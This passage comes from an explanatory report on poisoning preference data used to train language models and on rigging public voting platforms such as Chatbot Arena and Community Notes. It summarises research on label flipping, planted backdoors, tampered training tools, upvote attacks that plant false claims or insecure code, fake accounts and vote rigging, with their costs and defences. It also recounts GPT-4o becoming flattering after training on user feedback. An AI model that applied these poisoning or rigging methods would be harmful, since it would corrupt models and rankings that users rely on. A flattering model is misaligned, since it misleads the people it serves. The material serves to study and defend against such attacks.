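If the features stay fixed, a platform can also use the theory to find the minimum number of flips an attacker would need for any target reward model, and richer features never lower that minimum. If training also changes the features, as it usually does, the guaranteed minimum can be very low, though Kusaka and colleagues consider that case too pessimistic to describe real attacks.

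*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* applies a similar idea to DPO. A gradient is the direction in which the data push the model's weights, and here each flip changes it by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights are. To make training settle on a particular target model, the attacker has to cancel the push that the clean data exert away from that target. If this push has size g, and no response's features have a length above 1, the attacker needs at least

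g / (2τ)

flips, where τ is the DPO setting from the first section. The paper also proves that some targets are out of reach for a given number of flips, for instance when each flip has a small effect and the effects point in different directions. Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general.

The tests used far fewer labels than a real platform would. The researchers secretly flipped 7 of 50 labels or 10 of 401, calculated the model that would result, and checked whether their algorithms could recover the flips from it. On the set of 50, both algorithms found all seven, and one took about a ten-thousandth of a second. This shows that an attacker who knows the data and the gradients can quickly find a small attack if one exists. How many flips would make a full-sized chatbot dangerous is still unknown from these tests, because every target was chosen so that a known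 set of flips would reach it.

### A share of the data or a number of examples?

Collecting more genuine labels helps protect a company if the danger depends on the share of poisoned labels, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned labels. In the first case, doubling the genuine labels nearly halves a small adversary's share.

In pretraining, when a language model learns from huge amounts of text, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but planting the backdoor took no more poisoned documents.

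A comparable test for preference data would keep the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while adding clean ones. None of the experiments in the table does this, so they offer only indirect evidence.

Results from Baumgärtner and colleagues seem to suggest that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned comparisons rather than their share of the dataset, but the two datasets don't allow a fair test. The researchers added 3,500 poisoned comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 and 2,000 to one of 44,000. The poisoned share was more than four times as high in the smaller dataset, but both reward models preferred the planted response to the original favourite nearly 90% of the time. However, clean reward models already preferred the planted responses 65% of the time on the larger dataset and only 22% on the smaller one, so the attacker had less to change on the larger dataset.

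Evidence from the final stage of training supports the view that the share of poisoned data matters more than the absolute number of poisoned examples. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned 3% of the data, one pass through the prompts didn't produce a working backdoor, but two passes did. Training used poisoned prompts about 2,550 times over those two passes, more than the 2,130 times in a single pass with 5% poisoned. The backdoor was still weaker than at 5%, so they suggest that the share matters more. That seems a little strong for one comparison, especially as the second pass only repeated the same prompts.

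Whether an attacker must flip more labels in a larger dataset may depend on whether genuine labels contradict the attacker. Suppose the attacker wants the model to prefer a response that most people dislike. If the platform doubles its genuine labels and people's tastes stay the same, the attacker needs about twice as many flips to outweigh them. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Nika and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of comparisons an attacker must add similarly grows in proportion to the dataset.

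Genuine annotators never use a backdoor's secret word, so adding more of their labels doesn't directly contradict what the reward model learns about it from the poisoned ones. A fixed number of poisoned labels could therefore be enough to corrupt the reward model, however large the dataset grows. Their share of the dataset could still matter afterwards, because it determines how often the secret word appears in the last stage of the language model's training.

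A platform's growth doesn't protect it if the adversary adds accounts at the same rate. An adversary that writes 0.5% of the labels has 212 poisoned examples in Rando and Tramèr's dataset and 5,000 in a dataset of a million. Capping the labels per account helps only if the adversary can't keep opening new accounts.

### When the platform changes the labels

All these attackers depend on someone else's software to train the model. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (March 2025), Entezami and Naseh tested a version of the corrupted platform from the first section, where a company passes honest preference labels to a training tool that the attacker has written or tampered with. Many people use such tools without inspecting them, and one, TRL, had more than eight million downloads.

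The malicious tool uses a classifier to find comparisons on the attacker's chosen subject and reverses some or all of their labels before training. The tool behaves normally when the company works on anything else, which makes the tampering harder to discover.

Entezami and Naseh tested this using the example of a company that wants to reduce hate speech. Their classifier found hate speech in a quarter of the 6,192 comparisons they used. Reversing every label in that quarter lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. In most cases, language models trained with the corrupted reward models gave responses that the clean reward model scored lower.

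The evidence is preliminary. The language models were versions of GPT-2 with at most 762 million parameters. Entezami and Naseh report shifts in scores, not how often the models produced hate speech, and the clean reward model that scored the responses was right only about two-thirds of the time. The largest language model also seemed to get worse in general rather than more hateful.

Even so, this attacker could do a lot of damage without any accounts. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A on some question and the tool reverses all their labels, leaving A with 30%. An adversary that could only add labels would need to supply 57% of all the labels on that question to get the same result. Filtering annotators by agreement or by their record on a trusted set can't undo the reversal if it happens after the filters have run.

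The company would have to check the software itself. It could compare the labels that enter training with a copy it had stored elsewhere, or retrain the reward model with a separate tool and see whether the two models' scores differ on particular subjects.

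## Poisoning experiments with only a user's access

Most attackers in the previous section had more access than an ordinary chatbot user, who can only type a prompt, read the answer and click thumbs up or thumbs down. If such a user can plant a false claim in a model, keeping the weights secret protects a platform less than its operators might hope.

### Companies that train on users' clicks

These clicks matter only if a company trains on them, and at least two large companies have done so. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

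Nobody attacked the model. OpenAI initially assessed that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The episode is still relevant because the update passed OpenAI's checks before release. The automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight the clicks had, so we can't use the episode to estimate how many people would need to cooperate to change a model on purpose.

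*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at Meta in more detail. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a response. The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses, 10% of which had received a heart. They then trained a language model on this reward together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. With weights of 0.3 for hearts, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the model received 28% more hearts from real users. Models trained too hard on the heart reward learned to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

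The researchers tried removing examples that trained the reward model to penalize justified refusals, but this barely helped. In the end they did no major filtering and kept adversarial examples in the data, relying on the safety reward to limit the damage. That may work against requests for dangerous help, but a safety reward probably wouldn't penalize a false but harmless-looking statement about a company.

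### Planting a claim with upvotes

*LLM Hypnosis*, first published in July 2025, tests whether a user can plant such a statement. The user writes a prompt that makes the model choose at random between a false statement and a harmless one, then upvotes the false statement when it appears. The attack can affect other users because the trained model may favour the false statement even when they ask ordinary questions.

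Thumbs-up data don't come in pairs, so Hilel and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad. For a response y to a prompt x, KTO minimises

1 − σ( f · τ · (log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − z) )

f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, z measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and τ is a setting like the one in DPO. An upvote pushes the model to give that response more often than it did at the start. The training also affects similar prompts, so the false statement can spread beyond the attacker's own conversations.

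The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a seven-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of poisoned ratings and ordinary ones from a public dataset. They measured how often it gave a false statement a higher probability than a harmless alternative. For code, they tested whether the model favoured a version that skips a security check when connecting to a website. The table shows the main results from the 2025 version.

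| Planted content | What the attacker controls | Poisoned ratings | Ordinary ratings | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Prompts, responses and ratings | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 97% |
| Invented animals | Prompts and ratings | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% or 65% |
| False financial news | Prompts and ratings | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | Prompts and ratings | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
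| Insecure code | Prompts and ratings | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The higher of the two figures for ordinary users comes from prompts that also included a normal question about the animal. Letting the attacker write the responses raised the success rate from 65% to 97%. Neither attacker could read the model's weights, so this comparison doesn't measure how much that access would help.

The model's general knowledge barely changed. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from 63.2% to 62.9% when the attacker wrote the responses, and stayed around 60% in the other experiments. A company that checked only such scores would probably miss the attack.

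These are large effects, but choosing a false statement from two options is easier than volunteering it. The 2026 version therefore adds open-ended questions, with GPT-4o judging the answers to most of them. On these questions, the attack failed for invented facts and news but worked for insecure code, at about 60%. The researchers also lowered the learning rate for these tests, partly to stop the model from collapsing during training. TinyMMLU might not have revealed such a collapse, since it doesn't require the model to write anything.

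The later version also repeats the basic experiments with DPO. In the ICLR 2026 abstract, Hilel and colleagues say that the effects persist under both methods, but the effect under DPO was weak. The vulnerability may therefore depend more on the training method than the abstract suggests. The 2025 version concludes that a few hundred poisoned ratings can change a model's behaviour, but the insecure-code experiment used 2,000, or 40% of the training data.

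### Could one user supply enough ratings?

Someone who gives 50 ratings a day needs four days to produce the 200 used in the invented-animals experiment, and 20 days to produce the 1,000 used in the false-news experiment. Supplying 10% of a real company's training data is much harder. In Meta's dataset of a million examples, 10% would be 100,000, which equals the total number of hearts in the dataset.

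Most people rarely rate anything, though, which helps an adversary. Only about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages receive a heart. Suppose a service has a million accounts that all send the same number of messages, and an adversary's accounts put a heart on every response. Each of the adversary's accounts then gives 1,000 times as many hearts as an ordinary account. By the formula in the first section, one such account would give 0.1% of all the hearts, and 100 would give 9%. If hearts make up a tenth of the training data, as at Meta, those 100 accounts would supply about 0.9% of it.

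On a larger service, the same strategy takes more accounts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. If they rated responses as rarely as Meta's users give hearts, an adversary would need about 56,000 accounts to supply 10% of the ratings.

One user is therefore a serious threat only if the *number* of poisoned ratings matters more than their share. The false-news experiment tests this more directly than the experiments in the previous section, because it adds ordinary ratings while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed. When the ordinary ratings increased from 2,000 to 10,000, the poisoned share fell from 33% to 9%, but poisoning still raised the rate of false answers by 41 percentage points over unpoisoned training, compared with 58 before. This result is probably not a fluke, since the experiment used four headlines and 60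 training runs for each.

But the ordinary ratings probably did little to counteract the poisoned ones. Hilel and colleagues took them from a dataset on which the model had already trained, chosen partly because it should have little effect on the model's behaviour, and describe them as unrelated to the attack. On a real service, other users would ask about the same companies and might downvote false answers. The experiment also used at most 11,000 ratings, about a ninetieth of Meta's dataset, and nobody knows whether 1,000 poisoned ratings would still matter among a million.

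The simulated platform also accepted all ratings, without capping the number from each account, removing near-duplicate prompts or asking a second person to rate a response. Discarding ratings where the user's prompt had supplied the answer would presumably stop this version of the attack. The researchers acknowledge that commercial services may already have such filters. They told the major providers about the vulnerability.

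KTO trains the language model directly on the response that the user upvoted. With a separate reward model, the false claim would first have to appear in the language model's own samples, as in *Best-of-Venom*. Meta's method samples only four responses to each prompt, so a claim that the model makes in one of every 1,000 answers would have a 0.4% chance of appearing among them. The chance would be far higher if the company reused the adversary's prompts. No experiment has tested the attack on a system like Meta's.

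### A rival company with its own users

An adversary might be a company that wants to make a competitor's model less appealing to everyone, rather than to plant one particular claim. It would have an advantage over an ordinary user because it can collect preferences from its own customers.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study this case for image generators. The target company shows users several generated images and trains the next version of its generator on the ones they choose. A rival company collects images from the target and asks its own customers to compare them. It trains a surrogate reward model on their answers, then uses that model to decide which preferences its paid users should misreport on the target's site. The rival never reads the target's weights, but it assumes that both companies' customers have the same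 tastes.

Suppose a fraction φ of users are malicious. Genuine users score an image x as r(x), and malicious users score it as q(x). If each user chooses from a very large number of images, the share of x in the next version's output is

new share = old share × [ (1 − φ) · e^r(x) / average(e^r) + φ · e^q(x) / average(e^q) ]

For example, suppose half of the images show aeroplanes and half show trucks, and genuine users prefer aeroplanes three to one. Without malicious users, aeroplanes rise to 75% of the output in the next version. If 20% of users are malicious and prefer trucks three to one, aeroplanes rise to only 65%, but they keep gaining in later versions, so the attack slows the model's drift towards what genuine users prefer without reversing it.

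Wei and Zhang prove that malicious users can't stop this improvement if their scores are positively correlated with genuine ones. A negative correlation removes the guarantee but, as the example shows, doesn't always make the model worse. Wei and Zhang's attack therefore searches for label changes that make the correlation as negative as possible while keeping the false preferences similar enough to genuine ones to avoid detection.

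They tested the attack on an artificial dataset and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. In CIFAR-10, simulated users gave aeroplanes a score of 10, cars a 9 and so on down to trucks with a 1. Each version of the generator produced 50,000 images, of which 25,000 went into the next round of training. When the users chose honestly, the generator produced more and more aeroplanes. When the attack flipped 20% of the comparisons, the generator eventually produced mostly the least popular kinds of image. Flipping a random 20% did less damage, and the results varied from run to run. The attack also lowered average scores on CIFAR-100. Adding real photographs to the training data made the output more like the photographs, but didn't restore the users' preferences.

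The attack worked without an exact copy of the target's reward model. After one round on CIFAR-10, the average score was 6.36 with honest choices. It fell to 5.60 when the two companies' reward models had the same architecture and to 5.65 when they didn't, so the mismatch reduced the effect by only about 7%. Flipping the comparisons with the largest score gaps also gave 5.60. The test didn't include random flips, so it doesn't show how much the surrogate contributed in the first round.

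All the preferences in these experiments came from a formula, and people's tastes are harder to learn than a fixed ranking of ten objects. The attack also flips its chosen labels directly in the dataset. On a real site, paid users would have to wait for useful comparisons to appear, and the company might not use their answers. A fifth of the comparisons is also a large share to flip. The experiments support the idea that a rival could learn what to attack from its own customers, but they don't show whether it could get enough false labels into the target's data.

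### What secrecy protects

An adversary can learn about a hidden model by using it, studying an earlier version, analysing public preference data or training a surrogate. The evidence that these methods help is uneven.

| Source of knowledge | What the adversary could learn | Does an experiment show that it helps? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Which responses a prompt can produce | Yes. Hilel and colleagues rely on nothing else, although the effect is weak under DPO |
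| Released earlier versions | Features or weaknesses that the new version may share | No direct test. Kusaka and colleagues' attacker uses features from the starting model, but also sees all the labels |
| Public preference datasets | What genuine annotators tend to prefer | No direct test. Wei and Zhang use new preferences from similar simulated users |
| Surrogate models | Which labels would do the most damage | Yes for image generators with simulated users, but Rando and Tramèr found little consistent benefit for a backdoor |

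Earlier versions might be useful because companies rarely build a new model from scratch. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence with BadReward, an attack on image generators. In one scenario, the attacker can't read any part of the target but can insert complete comparisons, with images and labels. In the other, the attacker knows the weights of the reward model's public image encoder and submits pairs of images for honest people to label. The attacker uses the encoder to make images that look normal to people but that the reward model associates with something else.

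With 2% of the data poisoned in this second way, the reward models preferred the attacker's chosen content in 88% to 100% of test comparisons. Neither scenario matches a chatbot user's access, since the first attacker writes the responses and the second reads part of the model. But the second scenario suggests that a company gains less from hiding its finished reward model if it built that model on a component anyone can download.

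Secrecy does prevent an adversary from using the model's gradients to calculate the smallest set of labels they need to flip, as some attackers in the previous section did. This matters most when the adversary has few labels and has to outweigh many genuine ones, and less when they are planting a claim that nobody else is rating, because then they already know which response to upvote.

Keeping weights secret also doesn't prevent a competitor from learning what a company's users like. The company has more control over which ratings enter training. For example, if it discarded ratings on answers that users had supplied themselves, the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* would presumably fail even if the model's weights were public.

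## Simulated attacks on the records of real voting platforms

Companies that train on preference labels rarely publish the labels or the rule that combines them, so outsiders can't measure how much an adversary would gain from knowing that rule. Two platforms that collect votes for other purposes publish much of their voting data and their rules for combining votes. Researchers have added false votes to copies of this data, applied each platform's rule and measured how much the results changed.

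Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one before the site reveals their names. This looks much like preference labelling, and Arena also uses the Bradley-Terry model. But it scores each model rather than each response, so well over a million votes determine the order of fewer than 200 models. Voters write their own prompts but can't choose which models answer. Arena doesn't train a model on the scores, although, according to its policy, it shares conversations with companies testing unreleased models to help them improve.

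Community Notes, on the social network X, is less like RLHF than Arena is. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Each note has its own score, based on about 70 ratings on average, and X shows the note publicly once its score passes a threshold. Volunteers choose which notes to rate, so an adversary can use all its accounts to rate a single note, whereas on Arena it has to wait for its target to appear.

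### Recognising an anonymous model

Keeping the models anonymous is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that it offers little protection. They collected responses from 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words each model used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier could tell most target models from the rest with more than 95% accuracy. Asking "Who are you?" also worked, but Arena already discarded votes on conversations that mentioned a model's name.

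The researchers then simulated an adversary on a record of 1.7 million votes. The adversary started conversations until it recognised its target model, then voted for or against that model. It abstained whenever it did not recognise the target. The last column of the table compares the false votes with all votes on the same model, including the false ones.

| Change in rank | False votes | Conversations | Share of the model's votes |
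|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 | 3.9% |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 13.5% |

Among the top five models, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. The 3,127 votes that put Claude first are less than 0.2% of the record, so an adversary can again have a small share of all labels but a much larger share of the labels that matter. The number of conversations is so high because Arena picked two of about 130 models each time, so any one model appeared in about one conversation in 65.

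Huang and colleagues also estimated what such an attack would cost. If the adversary needs N actions and the platform allows m per account, the total is

⌈N / m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the classifier

Without any defences, the adversary needs only one account, and the only real expense is the classifier, at about $440. If Arena limited each account to 50 conversations, moving Claude from fifth to first would take more than 4,000 accounts. If Arena also ignored repeated prompts, the adversary would have to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, and the same move would cost around $450,000.

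That last figure is probably too high. In later tests, another team's classifier picked the right model out of 25 for nearly 80% of responses, even on prompts it hadn't trained on. A company promoting its own model may not need a classifier, because it can log the model's responses or add a hidden watermark to them.

Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and a check for unusual voters, and after working with the researchers it was adding logins and another bot test. Its operators said in the paper that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, which is only weak evidence that nobody had tried. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) describes a test in October 2024 in which a program got past the bot checks and submitted 100 votes to the live site. The program voted for a tie every time to avoid distorting the rankings, so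 the test doesn't show whether Arena would later have filtered out 100 votes for the same model.

The main experiment used an older and much smaller record of 55,000 votes. Making 10% of all votes random moved two of the three models studied by five places, while an adversary who supplied 10% of the votes raised all three by at least four. Careless voters can therefore disturb a ranking about as much as an adversary can, but they can't choose which model benefits.

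### Why votes on other models count

An adversary that votes only when its target model appears wastes most of its conversations. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) shows that votes in the other conversations can also change the target's rank. Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models affects the ranks of the rest.

Suppose the target T has won half of its contests with model S and has never been compared with its rival R, which has won 60 of its 100 contests with S. T therefore has the same score as S, and R is ahead of both by log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. If the adversary adds 20 votes for S over R, S and R have 60 wins each, and all three models have the same score, even though none of the added votes involve T.

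Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. They varied whether the adversary has the past votes or only the published scores, whether it can tell which models it is comparing, whether it knows how often Arena picks each model, and whether other people are voting at the same time. The table shows how many places the target rose. The first row is an average over several models, the next three are for one model that started in 92nd place, and the last is an average over four models on a 25-model leaderboard.

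| What the adversary faces | Votes only on its target | Votes on every pair, using past votes | Votes on every pair, using public scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal conditions | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Can't identify the models in half of the contests | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Target never appears | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Other people add 100,000 votes | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Anonymous models, unknown selection and other voters | 2 | 5 | 3 |

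The last row comes closest to a real attack. In that row, an adversary with only the public scores raised its target about three places, not much more than the two places gained by voting only on the target. The comparison slightly understates the advantage of using the scores, because Min and colleagues assumed that the simpler adversary always recognised its target. An adversary that also had the past votes raised its target about two places further.

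According to the paper's abstract, hundreds of false votes can improve a model's rank, but the comparison under ideal conditions used 20,000 false votes, a little over 1% of the record. The 10-place gains were also far down the leaderboard, where a model has less influence on anyone's choice.

Min and colleagues tried several defences. Suspending voters who abstained 100 times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from voting only on the target. Another defence compared each voter's choices with those of ordinary voters and caught the strategy based on past votes. When the adversary made about 20% of its votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the adversary lost less than 15% of its gain.

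A third defence discarded votes for any model that had less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results. The adversary still gained six or seven places. This filter would also discard every genuine vote for such a model, so it has the same drawback as filtering annotators by agreement with the majority.

### Honest votes on chosen prompts

An adversary on Arena can change a model's rank with honest votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated voters who always picked the response that people had preferred, but wrote their prompts in a language that favored the model they wanted to promote. Extra contests in Hungarian raised Reka Core from 33rd to 18th. The simulated adversary added up to 10,000 votes, about 10% of the dataset, although 500 were enough to change some ranks.

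A trusted set wouldn't catch this adversary, because the adversary's labels are correct. The same problem could arise on a labelling platform where annotators write the prompts, since they would decide which subjects the reward model learns most about. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and weighting each group equally, but this works only if the platform guesses the right groups. When they grouped prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematical content instead of by language, the adversary could still raise a model by up to 14 places in the ranking.

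They also tested how the number of false votes needed grows with the size of the dataset. It grew roughly in proportion, as expected when genuine votes contradict the false ones, so the effect of the attack in this test depends on the adversary's share of the votes. In a dataset of about 100,000 votes, moving a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the total. Arena's rankings for code and search are about that size. Its main text ranking has over five million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000.

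A platform could also publish how many false votes each comparison can withstand. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, calculate this number from the direct contests between two models. If one model wins 60% of them, every 100 new votes let the claim that it is better withstand up to about 20 more forged votes or 10 more altered ones, as in the earlier table on majorities. The guarantee holds even if the adversary sees every published number, and votes on other models can't affect it.

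On 1.8 million real votes, the method showed that the ranking of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. But when it covered every pair at once, it couldn't certify that GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the ranks companies most want may therefore depend on differences too small to protect from forged votes.

None of these simulations includes Arena's live defences, and outsiders can't easily tell what those now are. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* from 2024, which Huang and colleagues cite for the safeguards, is now marked as out of date. The current version, from April 2026, doesn't mention bots, logins or unusual voters. Under it, Arena may pick new and leading models more often, and it lists a model after at least 1,000 votes. An adversary would therefore do best to act soon after a launch, when its target appears often and has few genuine votes.

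### How Community Notes separates quality from viewpoint

Unlike Arena, Community Notes gives higher scores to notes that people with opposing views both find helpful, so one political camp can't simply outvote the other. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one adversary could imitate both sides. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI.

The rating that volunteer u gives to note n counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The algorithm predicts it as

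μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average level of all ratings and i_u is how generously this volunteer rates. The volunteer's viewpoint f_u is a position on a single scale, which usually corresponds to left and right in politics, and f_n is the note's slant on the same scale. The note's score is i_n, the part of its ratings that the other terms don't explain. The algorithm fits all these numbers by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. A note typically needs a score above 0.40 to appear publicly.

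Suppose μ and i_u are both 0.17, about their real averages, and a note's raters have viewpoints of either 0.5 or −0.5. If one side rates the note 1 and the other rates it 0, subtracting 0.34 leaves 0.66 and −0.34. A slant of 1 explains the difference, and the score is the midpoint, 0.16, so the note stays hidden. If both sides rate it 1, the slant is zero and the score is 0.66. (The penalty would lower these figures somewhat.)

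### One adversary on both sides

The adversary in *Gaming Consensus* has k accounts. It can't see the viewpoint X's system assigns to each user or the slant it assigns to each note, but it can recalculate both because X publishes the code and all the ratings after 48 hours. For notes too recent to be in the data, Selvam and colleagues trained a small model to predict the score and slant from the text.

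They then simulated 100 accounts, each assigned a different viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. Each account rated 100 existing notes as a person with that viewpoint would. When the researchers added these ratings to the record and ran the algorithm, it placed the accounts between −0.4 and 0.4, so one adversary's accounts passed for a politically varied crowd. If those accounts all rate the same note helpful, the algorithm counts this as agreement between people who normally disagree.

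Selvam and colleagues estimated how many such ratings it would take to publish a note. They did this for notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. The table shows the percentage of notes for which fewer than 10 extra ratings would be enough. Each row includes the notes in the rows above it.

| Notes with a score below | With viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | With viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
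|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the publication threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main figure, "up to 10.7% of lower quality notes", therefore covers only recent notes that score below the median, and the introduction also limits it to scores based on at least 10 ratings. The figure assumes accounts with more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts achieved. For the simulated accounts, it is 7.0%. The worst notes were almost impossible to publish this way, while notes just below the threshold were much easier. The algorithm only measures how people rated a note, so a low score doesn't mean the note is false.

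The researchers also found that rating a note "not helpful" can raise its score. The algorithm in effect draws a line through the ratings, from one end of the political scale to the other, and the score is the line's height in the middle. Suppose all the existing raters have viewpoints near −0.5 and like the note. If someone at −1 dislikes it, the line tilts upwards towards the middle and the score rises. A platform that looked for manipulation only among a note's supporters would miss that account.

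### Why agreement across viewpoints isn't enough

The algorithm infers a volunteer's viewpoint from their ratings. An adversary can therefore make its accounts appear to hold opposing viewpoints by having them disagree on old notes, then have them all support a new one. Requiring support from both sides is a greater obstacle for a group of real partisans, whose past ratings reveal which side they are on, than for an adversary with no loyalty to either side, which can prepare its accounts' rating histories in advance.

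Some of the planning may be unnecessary. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the algorithm treats new volunteers as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes, so it counts their support as coming from the middle. The algorithm also gives all volunteers equal influence over its estimate of a note's quality, after adjusting for their viewpoints.

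Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to volunteers whose ratings follow the estimated quality of notes after allowing for viewpoint. In tests on real ratings with simulated attacks, this substantially reduced the attacks' effect on the targeted notes. The weighting might help less against the adversary that Selvam and colleagues describe, whose accounts agree closely with the algorithm's predictions for their first 100 ratings. Those ratings would probably earn the accounts a high weight before they start to lie.

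A labelling platform would face the same difficulty if it wanted a reward model to please several groups and inferred those groups from the labels, as Chhan and colleagues' method does. An adversary could place some accounts in each group and then have them all give the same labels on the subject it cares about.

### What manipulating a note would cost

Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost about $30.50. Nearly all of that is for the 10 accounts the adversary needs, each with a phone number that costs $3 a month. The 10 ratings cost about five cents each, and the model that predicts scores from text costs almost nothing to train.

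The sum leaves out the 100 earlier ratings each simulated account needed to establish its viewpoint. At five cents per rating, these would add $50 for 10 accounts, more than the phone numbers cost. Accounts must also be at least six months old before they can rate notes. But an adversary could automate the ratings and use the same accounts on many notes, which might lower the cost per note again.

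Reusing accounts is risky, though, because X looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes as each other, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the political scale, but the adversary's accounts can provide those. The simulation includes none of these safeguards. It also stops when a note passes the threshold, whereas on the real site publication attracts more raters, who may push a bad note back below the threshold.

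After the study, X added a defence that makes attacks more expensive. X asks some volunteers to rate particular notes, and now calculates a second score from only the ratings it requested. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't publish the note. If X asked a random 1% of volunteers about each note, an adversary would need about 1,000 accounts for 10 of them to be asked, and the estimated cost would rise to about $3,000. Selvam and colleagues give this hundredfold increase as an example and don't report how much the deployed version raises the cost.

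The defence is a form of random assignment. Volunteers can still rate any note they like, and X keeps these extra ratings, but they alone are not enough to publish a note.

### Who benefits from publication?

Publishing the rule and the votes helps an adversary. On Community Notes, an adversary can give its accounts a particular viewpoint only if it can estimate how the algorithm will interpret their ratings. On Arena, the public ranking helps false voters hide. Huang and colleagues found that they could easily detect an adversary that voted at random whenever its target model was absent, but not one that followed the published ranking in those contests.

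Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking so that anyone who copies it can be detected. More inaccuracy made copying easier to detect, but it also put more models in the wrong order for everyone else. X's 48-hour delay is a milder measure that forces an adversary to predict the scores of new notes, although predictions from text alone worked well enough for the simulated accounts.

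Outsiders gain from publication too. The simulations in this section depend on public records, and one of the simulations led X to change its algorithm. Secrecy also wouldn't prevent the most basic attack on Arena, in which someone recognises a model and votes for it, because that requires no access to past votes and almost no knowledge of the rule.

In Min and colleagues' most realistic test, an adversary could gain three places using public scores alone and about two more with access to past votes. A platform therefore has some reason to delay or withhold individual votes. It has less reason to hide the rule it uses, because a defence such as random assignment still works when the adversary knows exactly how it operates.

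## How many accounts one adversary can hold

Random assignment keeps an adversary's share of the labels close to its share of the accounts, but it doesn't limit how many accounts the adversary opens. The proofs about a coordinated minority don't limit this either, because they assume that genuine annotators hold more than half of the accounts. On a platform with 980 genuine annotators, an adversary with 20 accounts has 2% of the total, one with 109 has 10%, and one with 980 has half.

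### What Douceur proved

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur asked how a system can tell whether two accounts belong to different parties. He considered networks that store copies of a file on several machines so that no single hostile machine can destroy it. The copies don't protect the file if one party runs all the machines.

Members of such a network know strangers only by their messages. If no authority certifies identities, members can test each newcomer themselves or accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for.

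Two newcomers can prove they are different parties only by doing something one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur proved that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can therefore pass as at least ρ members. If the tests aren't simultaneous, one party can take them one after another and pass as any number of members.

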